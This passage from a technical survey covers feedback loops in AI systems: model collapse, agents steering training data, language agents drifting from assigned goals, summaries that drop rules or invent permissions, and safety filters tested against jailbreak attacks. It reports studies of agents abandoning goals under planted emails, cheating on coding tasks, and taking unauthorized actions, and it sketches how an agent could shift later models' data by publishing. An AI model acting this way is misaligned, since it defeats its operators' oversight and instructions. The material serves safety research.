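| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The third column shows that the benefit doesn't come only from having more data. Keeping the real batch matters too.

Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern. Test error rose when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the original stories, which the experiment treated as real data. For a model that generates faces, adding generated images to the earlier data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

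The papers reach opposite conclusions partly because they make these different assumptions about old data, and partly because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that grows without limit, so by their definition accumulation avoids collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, the accumulating model in the last row has collapsed, because its error is more than 160 times as large as it would be with real data.

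Accumulating data doesn't always prevent collapse, even by the more lenient definition. Barzilai and Shamir (*When Models Don't Collapse*, 2025) prove that under standard statistical assumptions it can, even as the share of real data approaches zero. But they also construct models that violate some of those assumptions and collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data stays in the training set.

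Web data mix human and generated text, because people keep writing and nobody labels the generated text. Turgeman and Tirer analyse this case for a normal distribution. Let s be the generated share of each new batch, with all batches pooled. After t rounds, a new batch is about 1/t of the pool, and its real part corrects about (1 − s)/t of the remaining error in the mean, so the squared error shrinks in proportion to t^(−2(1−s)). With any fixed share of real data, the error therefore eventually goes to zero, but when s exceeds one half it falls more slowly than with real data alone.

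| Generated share of new data | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | 10¹⁵ times |

At 99% the loop is stable in theory, but it would take longer than a human lifetime to settle. By these figures, at a generated share of 90% to 95% and a million samples, a detector that let developers discard everything generated would help about as much as having 1,000 times more real data.

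### Selection moves the fixed point

The generated data discussed so far have been random samples of a model's output. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), developers who use generated data on purpose rarely use random samples. They filter text with grammar checkers or have another language model judge it. Generated data on the web are also selected. For example, Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures per request, and the training set JourneyDB contains only those that users chose to enlarge.

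Ferbach and colleagues show that if users pick from many candidates, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a more appealing kind of picture by a constant. Suppose the constant is 2 and that kind starts at 10% of the output. Without real data, it reaches 78% after five rounds and 99% after ten, and everything else eventually disappears. The process is equivalent to training the model to maximize users' approval, with a penalty for departing from the original model that weakens every round.

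Real data prevent the complete takeover, but they don't bring the model back to the truth. If p is the favoured kind's share of the output and r is the share of real data in training, the loop settles where

p = 0.1·r + (1 − r)·2p/(1 + p).

| Real share of training data | Where the favoured kind settles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 0% | 100% |

Without selection, every row except the last would settle at 10%. Under Bertrand and colleagues' theorem, retraining returns to the model that best fits the real data, but with selection that model is no longer a fixed point. A proof that the loop settles would still be correct for the 82% row.

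Filtering for quality has a similar effect. Yi and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, retraining becomes a contraction when a verifier accepts or rejects each generated sample, which it is not without the filter. However, the model converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth rather than to the truth itself. Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and each round halves the model's distance to that estimate. A model that starts at −2 moves to −0.5, 0.25, 0.63 and 0.81. Its error shrinks for two rounds and then grows, so a developer who stopped testing after the second round would think the method worked.

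In another experiment, an image generator was trained on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained 40 times on the tenth of its own output that a verifier rated highest. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator's error score (FID, where lower is better) improved to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Filtering therefore adds information only if the verifier has information that the model lacks.

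The selectors' preferences can also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), simulated users come to prefer whatever the model shows them. Without real data, a slight initial advantage for one kind of output can become permanent. In one run, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of generated pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds. In another, which started with different preferences, cats took over instead. When 90% of each round's data were real, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

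The theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if the share of generated pictures is small enough, but the limit shrinks exponentially as users become more selective. At the selectivity used in the experiment, the limit is less than one generated picture in ten billion. The simulated loop was stable with one in ten, which the proof does not explain.

### An agent that chooses what gets written

These results take the real share r as given, but an agent can change r by publishing documents. Suppose people write 100 documents in each round, a tenth of which promote some product, and an agent publishes another 100, favouring such documents by the same factor of 2. If each round's documents train the next model, the promotional share settles at 25%. If the agent publishes 900 instead, the share settles at 82%, although neither the agent's preferences nor the human writing has changed. By changing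 how much it publishes, the agent sets λ, the quantity that Bertrand and colleagues' condition limits.

The 0.1 in the formula stands for what people would write anyway, but the agent may also influence what they write. If people's writing moves even slightly towards the agent's mix every round, and nothing pulls it back, the only remaining fixed points are 0% and 100%. A share that starts at 10% then climbs towards 100%, no matter how much of the data people write.

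*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that retraining can push a model away from users' preferences if some selectors deliberately choose documents that go against those preferences.

Developers can restore the guarantee by including an archive of data that the agent cannot write or influence, if they keep the archive's share of the training data fixed however much the agent publishes. Suppose half of each round's data comes from the archive, a quarter from the agent and a quarter from people who gradually copy the agent. The promotional share then settles at 25% instead of 100%. Text from before the agent's release would serve as the archive, but it contains nothing about later events, so developers must still get that information from sources the agent can reach.

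## A language agent that reads its own text

A language agent can change its own later behaviour without retraining because it reads what it has written. Its weights stay fixed while its context fills with its earlier messages, the results of its actions and the notes it has saved. The context is therefore the natural choice of state, and the question is how it evolves as the agent repeatedly reads and writes.

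### Why the loop is stable on paper

Take a model that reads nothing but its own output. Each new token joins the end of the context, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The next context then depends only on the present one and on chance, which makes the loop a Markov chain. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that if every token always has some probability of coming next, the chain has exactly one long-run distribution, and it approaches that distribution from any prompt. The reason is that the model can get from any context to any full window in K tokens, where K is the window's length, so it can never be trapped. After n tokens, the probability of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

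(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K tokens.

Zekri and colleagues computed the whole chain for a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 14 possible contexts. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. The chain settled in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and in about 30 steps at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

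The bound is useless for a real model. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, so there are about 10^9628 full windows. The probabilities of ending up in each add up to 1, so ε is at most 10^−9628, and the bound takes more than 10^9630 tokens to fall to one half. The true chain may settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem also doesn't describe what the model writes once it has settled, and its main assumption is a problem for safety. If every token is always possible, then every text is too, and the model will eventually write any given harmful sentence with probability 1. A set of contexts can be forward invariant only if it contains every full window.

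Deployed agents often violate the assumption. Many systems discard the least likely tokens, and an agent with tools can take irreversible actions, such as deleting a file that has no backup. The chain may then have several long-run distributions, and which one the agent reaches can depend on its prompt or on chance.

### Stable and usually off-task

Two states are enough to show how little this kind of stability promises. Suppose an agent is either on-task or off-task. At each step it leaves its task with probability 0.001, and if it is off-task it returns with probability 0.0001. If p is the probability that it is on-task, then

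p(next) = 0.999·p + 0.0001·(1 − p) = 0.9989·p + 0.0001.

This is a contraction with factor 0.9989, so p converges to 0.0001/0.0011, or one eleventh, from any starting value.

| Steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being on-task | 99% | 91% | 39% | 9% |

A developer who tests the agent for ten steps will see it on-task 99% of the time. With a higher return probability of 0.01, the ten-step figure is still 99%, but the long-run figure becomes 91%. Developers can't distinguish these agents with short tests, which contain too little off-task time to show how often an agent returns to the task. Even a hundred runs of ten steps have a 37% chance of containing no off-task time.

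In this model, if a reminder arrives every 100 steps and always puts the agent back on-task, the original agent is on-task about 95% of the time instead of 9%.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that real conversations have a restoring force. They measure drift as the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In their account, drift fluctuates around an equilibrium. Random noise pushes it away from that level, and reminders reduce drift.

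In one eight-turn test, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone while receiving new instructions to be chattier. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B played customers of a shop or an airline for about ten turns. Divergence did not grow steadily in either test. In the customer test, two reminders of the goal lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the responses by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

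Dongre and colleagues estimated the equilibrium by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, as a function of the current divergence. If the line has slope b, each turn multiplies a deviation from equilibrium by 1 + b.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Factor 1 + b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
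| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Reminders lowered the estimate for two models and raised it for Llama 3.1 70B. Dongre and colleagues take the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force, but a short series tends to produce a negative slope even when there is no such force. For instance, the highest of eight readings can only be followed by an equal or lower one.

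A coin-toss walk shows how strong this effect is. A quantity that goes up or down by 1 at random, with nothing pulling it back, can follow 128 different paths over eight readings. The same regression gives a negative slope for 118 of these paths, and the average slope over all 128 is −0.57. For 30 of them, the slope is at least as steep as the −0.96 in the first row.

Several of the measured slopes are close to −1, as they would be if the readings were unrelated and scattered around a fixed level. That counts against drift that builds up over eight turns, which supports part of the paper's conclusion. But if each reading is unrelated to the last, no deviation is being gradually corrected either. In the last row, the fitted equation describes an oscillation that grows by 44% a turn, so its equilibrium is unstable. With only seven changes to fit, this is more likely noise than a real oscillation.

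The two-state agent would also pass a test of this length. Much longer runs would give better evidence, as would pushing an agent off course and checking whether it returns.

### Loops that contract and loops that run downhill

The prompt can strongly affect how a text loop behaves. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) fed a small model's output back to it for 50 steps, starting from a sentence about music. When the model was told to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning, consecutive versions had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 (1 means identical), and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. When it was told to summarize the sentence and then negate it, consecutive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable cluster formed.

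Tacheny calls the paraphrasing loop contractive but offers no formal guarantee. A mathematical contraction would bring together loops that start from different sentences, but the experiment used only one starting sentence. A good paraphraser should keep sentences with different meanings apart. Like the reactor with k = 0.1, it would have many equilibria, one for each meaning, so small changes of meaning would persist.

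Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for something closer to a Lyapunov function. They tested whether each state f has a potential V(f) such that, for any two states,

ln[P(f→g)/P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g),

up to a constant scale. The model then moves downhill more readily than uphill, and the differences around any closed circuit of states add up to zero.

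In one experiment, GPT-5 Nano received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and had to produce another. Song and colleagues found 140 sets of three words with measured transitions between every pair, and the circuits agreed with the prediction to within sampling error. They also recorded 50,228 transitions by an agent that proposes formulas to fit data. For that agent, the two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.92.

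The potential V would be a Lyapunov function if no transition ever raised it. Song and colleagues wrote out an explicit potential for the formula agent and checked 9,769 of its more probable transitions. About 70% lowered the potential, 26% raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The agent therefore clearly tends to lower the potential, but because some transitions raise it, the potential does not certify stability.

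A model drifts towards states with low potential, which need not be good ones. In the two-state example, ln(0.001/0.0001) is 2.3, so the on-task state has the higher potential and the agent moves to a lower one when it abandons its task. Song and colleagues likewise note that the formulas their agent favoured did not necessarily fit the data better.

### Agents pushed off course

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as maximizing profit, while the agents received emails and news stories favoring a different one, such as cutting emissions. All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted from their set goal to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

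In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, all of which stayed essentially on-goal for 30 steps. The researchers then gave these models the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, where the goal switched partway through, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time.

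An agent's own record can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. For these models, pursuing the assigned goal looks like an equilibrium that survives small disturbances but has a region of attraction that a misleading history can move them out of. Ten steps are too few to tell whether a model would return slowly or not at all.

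Longer runs look more like the two-state chain. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually make money, but all the models sometimes fall into a "meltdown" loop, and few of those runs recover. These breakdowns are not clearly linked to how full the context window is.

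How well an agent recovers also depends on the kind of text it reads. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in agents' contexts and checked for their effects ten turns later. On Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences and instructions still affected all ten trials. The influence of personas fell from 90% to 10%, and the model corrected the false facts, although two Qwen models did not. A single measure of drift could therefore miss a disturbance that persists while the agent recovers from others.

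### Summaries that lose rules and invent them

When a long-running agent's context is nearly full, the software running the agent usually prompts the model for a summary, deletes the history and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. A rule that exists only in the context is lost unless the summary includes it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed three rules against cheating in a programming task.

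| Compaction | 1st | 10th | 15th | 30th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | 0.92 | 1.93 | 2.41 | 2.65 |

In the two-state picture, the return probability is now zero, because nothing restates a lost rule. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries were missing an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and Claude Opus 4.6's were missing 0.51. The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules didn't explain it. Task scores would not have revealed the loss, since agents can recover their goal and progress from their files.

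The same bias appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Summaries can also add rules. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, ran two small open models on tasks with an exact record of what the agent was allowed to do. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and false permissions in 0.1%. For the other model, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. In one case, someone approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary described the change as approved on one condition and left out the withdrawal. The agent made the change in two of four runs that continued from this summary, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler.

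Across 120 runs from summaries with false permissions, this replacement reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7. Chu chose that comparison after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Chu's preplanned test found no significant effect for invented restrictions.

One simple fix is to keep the rules outside the summary and reinsert them after every compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) recommends this but notes that it works only for rules that someone can quote, and that text impersonating the operator can defeat it. In the two-state model, reinsertion would act like the regular reminder.

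### What no general method can decide

Keeping notes in files can also expand what a language agent is able to compute. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with a limited context is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. With unlimited memory that it can read and write, it can carry out any computation. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, show that a growing text can serve as that memory. The model repeatedly reads two symbols near the front of the text and adds one or two at the end. They found a prompt with which a Llama 4 model correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate any computer.

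This limits what anyone can prove about such agents in general. No checker can correctly decide, for every agent with unlimited memory, whether it will ever reach a forbidden state, such as deleting a customer's database. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any computer program ever finishes, by checking an agent that runs the program harmlessly and deletes the database only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program. If one existed, we could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

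*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the same construction to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

Much simpler systems have this problem too. Consider

x(next) = clip(A·x),

where x is a list of numbers, A is a fixed table of coefficients, and clip replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Without clipping, a standard calculation on A shows whether every path goes to zero. With it, Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that no algorithm can decide, for every A, whether zero is asymptotically stable from every starting point. Clipping makes the difference because it can act as a logic gate. If 1 means true and −1 means false, clip(x + y − 1) is true only when x and y both are. The digits of the numbers can serve as unlimited memory.

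Clipping is common in engineering, since every motor and cooler has a maximum output. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, extends the theorem to model predictive control, a widely used industrial method that chooses each action by optimizing a short forecast. Let the plant be x(next) = 2A·x + u. The controller picks u to minimize |u|² + |x(next)|² while keeping every component of x(next) between −1 and 1. Substituting u = x(next) − 2A·x turns this cost into

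2·|x(next) − A·x|² + 2·|A·x|².

The best choice is therefore clip(A·x), the permitted point closest to A·x, so an ordinary controller that looks only one step ahead reproduces the undecidable system exactly.

AI has since helped extend these limits. In *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Korda (2026) credits the title result to ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

### Particular agents can still be proved safe

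The undecidability theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every agent, but they don't prevent a proof about a particular one. If A halves every number, for example, a one-line proof shows that |x|² is a Lyapunov function for the clipped system. An agent whose credentials allow it to read a database but not write to it can't delete anything through that connection, whatever it computes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, therefore goes too far when it concludes from undecidability that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance.

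*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws the more useful conclusion that developers should build guarantees into a system's architecture. It proposes, among other things, a design that always stops after a finite number of steps.

Real agents also have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. A deterministic system with N bits of memory, including the memory of everything it interacts with, has at most 2^N states. A checker can run the system until it reaches a forbidden state or returns to an earlier one. If it returns to an earlier state first, it will repeat the same cycle forever and never reach a forbidden state. But even a 1,000-byte file has about 10^2408 possible contents, so in general the check would take far too long to finish.

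The calculation becomes practical when the state is small. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from an exact model of a small environment. At each state the agent can reach, the method queries the language model for an action and adds to a Markov chain only the states that action can lead to. A conventional model checker then calculates exactly whether the chain satisfies the safety requirement. The method needs a language model that always gives the same answer in the same state and keeps no memory between steps. An agent that reads its own notes would qualify only if the notes were part of the state, and the number of states would then explode again.

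A weaker guarantee is possible for agents with notes if their running time is limited. If the chance of a forbidden action is at most one in a million at each step, whatever the agent has read or written so far, the chance of one within 1,000 steps is at most 0.1%. But the agent's own actions may take it outside the cases the tests covered, as with the language model that supervised the robot.

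## Safety filters around language agents

The safety filter that kept the robot from the wall needed a gap to protect, a sensor to measure the gap, and a model of how each command would change it. A language model has no obvious counterpart to any of these, so anyone applying the method to one has to choose them. Researchers have tried a score computed inside the model, a prediction of how close an agent will come to an accident, and a fixed list of permitted actions, and what each proof covers depends on that choice.

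### Correcting the text as the model writes it

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats the hidden state at layer 20 as the system to control. Its method, BarrierSteer, needs a function b that is positive at safe hidden states and negative at unsafe ones. Nobody can write such a function by hand, so the researchers train small neural networks to approximate it. They collected responses to requests for 320 kinds of harmful behaviour, used an existing classifier to label each response safe or unsafe, and gave every token's hidden state the label of the whole response. This produced about 2.75 million labelled examples per model.

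During generation, the filter computes b at each new hidden state. If the value is negative, it looks for the change u that is closest to the model's own change, h_new − h_old, and satisfies

∇b(h_new)·u + α·b(h_new) ≥ 0.

The model then continues from h_old + u. This is the robot's barrier condition with the simplest possible dynamics, because the filter can overwrite the hidden state directly.

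Suppose the hidden state is a single number equal to its own safety score, and α = 0.01, as in the main experiments. If the score falls from 2 to −1, the condition requires u ≥ 0.01, and the filter sets the score to 2.01. If the score falls from −1 to −2, the filter raises it only to −0.98, so one correction may not return the state to the safe set.

BarrierSteer normally uses four of these networks and merges their scores into one smooth function that is never higher than the lowest score. The merged condition has an exact formula for u, so a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token on a small model, compared with 191 milliseconds for an earlier method that ran an optimization at each token.

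The theorem assumes that, near the current hidden state, the state moves as the filter directs. If so, a state inside the learned safe set stays there, and a state outside it violates the safety constraint by an amount that shrinks exponentially. But in a real model, later layers transform the corrected state, the software chooses a token, and that token affects the next hidden state. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can turn a state with a safe score into unsafe text, and they claim no worst-case guarantee.

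Their experiments test how much this matters. Each cell below gives the rate without and then with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of an attack tuned to the defended model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% |
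| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% |

The nine known attacks also supplied the training data, although the tests used harmful behaviours absent from it. The theorem applies equally to both kinds of attack, so the gap between the two columns comes from errors in the learned safe set, and an attacker can search for those errors. The 53% for Gemma is an average over training runs with very different results.

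Stronger steering stops more attacks but damages the model. With α = 1, the tuned attack succeeded against Qwen2 only 3% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Even at the normal setting, Qwen2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 25% to 13%, which is hard to reconcile with Tran and colleagues' statement that its abilities were preserved. Three other steering methods caused almost the same drop, so something in the shared setup may be the cause.

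The merging formula also makes the filter easy to extend. In a separate test, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. Qwen2 gave harmful responses 22.8% of the time without a filter, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged.

### Keeping a margin from the threshold

An ordinary barrier lets the score come arbitrarily close to the threshold, which leaves no room for errors in the classifier. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin. They let h be the threshold γ minus the toxicity score of the last token, and require h to stay above a positive number ε. Their barrier Lyapunov function,

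V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)),

is small when h is large and grows without limit as h falls towards ε. The filter enforces

dV/dt ≤ −β·(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where h_c is a comfortable clearance above ε. V can then never exceed the larger of its starting value and V(h_c). Since V would have to become infinite for h to reach ε, h never gets there.

The simulation uses γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and h_c = 0.3. If h starts at 0.2, V starts at 0.69, which is above V(0.3) = 0.41. V therefore stays at or below 0.69, and h stays at or above 0.2.

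The theorem concerns an idealized transformer in which the network's layers play the part of time. The filter acts on the first token, while the classifier reads the last one, so the filter can influence the score h only by changing its acceleration. The proof therefore covers only some prompts. With β = 2, a prompt that starts at h = 0.2 is covered only if it is already moving away from the threshold at about 0.12 per unit of time. The guarantee also lapses if the path through the layers enters a region where the filter no longer affects the score.

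Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with their filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier. No run crossed the threshold, but two violated the margin the theorem guarantees, probably because the computer applied its corrections in steps rather than continuously. When an adversary disturbed the control signal by up to 0.1, 18% of runs crossed the threshold with their filter and 55% with the ordinary barrier. Keeping the extra distance took about 56 times as much control effort. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

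Even a perfect version of either filter would guarantee only a classifier's score, while the harm depends on what happens after the text leaves the model. If an agent writes a command that deletes a folder, and nothing in its context reveals what the folder contains, the command gets the same score whether it removes temporary files or a company's only copy of its customer records.

### Predicting how close an agent will come to failure

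*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines safety by outcomes instead. Its filter, ReGuard, starts from a margin ℓ(s) that measures how far the world is from failure. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and it is negative after a crash. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

A course of action is only as safe as its worst moment, so its value is the smallest margin it will ever produce. The value of a state is the best that any policy can achieve from there:

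V(state) = maximum over policies of the minimum of ℓ over all future times.

If V is at least zero, some policy avoids failure forever. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the next margin or the smallest one after that, so an action a has the value

Q(state, a) = min(ℓ(next state), V(next state)),

and V(state) is the largest Q among the available actions. The filter passes an action if Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the largest Q.

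Suppose a car that cannot stop has these two options:

| Action | Next margin | Smallest later margin, with the best driving | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.8 m | −0.1 m | −0.1 m |
| Steer left | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |

A filter that checks only the next step would prefer to go straight. ReGuard would steer left.

Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate Q. In the driving test, the car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and at each step the agent chooses left, right or straight. It receives only a text description of the car's position, heading and the distances around it. For this task, the value also accounts for whether the car reaches the far end of the road, so ReGuard can drive by itself.

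| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, not trained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for three other Llama models, intervening only when its monitor predicted trouble. It gave the highest success rate of the filters they compared. A monitor trained to detect actions that would cause a crash at the next step had the fewest failures, but only because it stopped the simulation, which is not an option for a moving car. Pairing this monitor with a good recovery policy hardly raised its success rate, because it often intervened too late to save the car.

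The shopping test was much smaller, with only eight carts, each over a $50 budget. The agent could remove at most five items to get a cart below the budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The model ReGuard was trained from succeeded with five, and a difference of two carts is weak evidence of improvement.

### Why the learned values prove nothing

If the equation for Q held exactly at every state, the filter would come with a proof. ReGuard only approximates a solution, and the approximation begins with the equation itself. The original equation is not a contraction, so repeated updates need not settle on one answer. Pandya and colleagues therefore train with

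Q = (1 − γ)·ℓ + γ·min(ℓ, V),

where ℓ and V refer to the next state, and γ, here a discount factor, is 0.99. This is a contraction, but it gives less weight to distant failures. Suppose a car will stay 1 metre from danger for the next n steps and then end up 1 metre off the road, whatever it does. Its discounted value is 1 − 2·0.99^n, which is positive once n reaches 69. A perfect solution to the discounted equation would therefore class this doomed car as safe.

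Training adds its own errors. If the learned Q is never wrong by more than e, the action with the highest learned value may be worse than the best action by as much as 2e, and the filter can lose that much safety at every step. With a true value of 0.5 metres and an error of at most 2 centimetres, we can guarantee only 12 steps. Nobody has established such a bound for ReGuard. The true state of the simulated car consists of three numbers, but ReGuard takes as input a description that its network represents with about 379,000 numbers. The verifiers for neural-network controllers needed hours for some systems with fewer than ten variables.

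ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the proposed actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy would have failed to save the car, and it passed the rest as safe. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no formal guarantee. They suggest adding a statistical guarantee with conformal prediction, which would have the same weakness here as it has for Du and Chan's language-model supervisors.

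### When the filter can only persuade

In Pandya and colleagues' third test, the filter could only write a sentence of advice to a driver, played by another language model, and the driver decided what to do. The researchers put the correct action in the filter's prompt, so it only had to work out how to word the advice. One version of the driver had no special instructions, while the other followed only advice that seemed urgent.

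| Driver | Advice | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | When the monitor predicts danger | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary | At every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | When the monitor predicts danger | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | At every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

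The last row shows how much the outcome depends on the driver, since nearly half the runs failed even with correct advice available at every step. A barrier proof requires that some available command satisfy the safety condition. Here the commands are sentences, and there may be no sentence that works on a stubborn driver. Any guarantee would have to include a model of how the driver responds, which is much harder to justify than a model of a steering motor.

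Training for safe outcomes also rewards whatever wording gets the driver to comply. For the driver who heeded only urgent advice, ReGuard stressed the obstacle's danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. That warning was reasonable, but the objective does not require warnings to be accurate. If exaggeration worked better, training would favour it, much as training on ratings taught chatbots to influence their users.

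Even when ReGuard advised the urgency-seeking driver only if the monitor prompted it to, it intervened at 72% of steps. A real driver who received that many urgent warnings would probably begin to ignore them. The simulated driver follows the same instructions throughout, so the test misses this effect. Suppose a trip has ten critical moments and the driver follows each warning with probability 0.95. The driver then has a 60% chance of following all ten. If frequent alarms lower the probability per warning to 0.8, that chance falls to 11%. The filter would have degraded its own actuator, the driver, just as the reactor's regulator did when scale built up in its pipes. Emergency brakes would avoid this problem because they don't depend on the driver believing the warning.

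### An agent with a fixed catalogue of actions

*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) restricts an agent before it acts. The agent defends a company's network by changing the settings of the security software that records activity on each computer and blocks suspicious programs. A language model chooses the strategy, but it can act only through tools that follow fixed rules. These tools estimate what the attacker has done, calculate the attacker's best response, and analyse an attack graph, which maps the routes an intruder could take through the network. Each action must come from a finite catalogue, and software enforces this limit where the tools return their output.

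The certificate is a Lyapunov function whose proof Prinos and colleagues checked in Lean. It establishes that the defender's actions can steer the modelled system, that the defender can infer the system's state from incomplete sensor data, and that the system is input-to-state stable when an intelligent attacker supplies the disturbance. Two more results extend the certificate to any controller and any attacker that choose from the catalogues.

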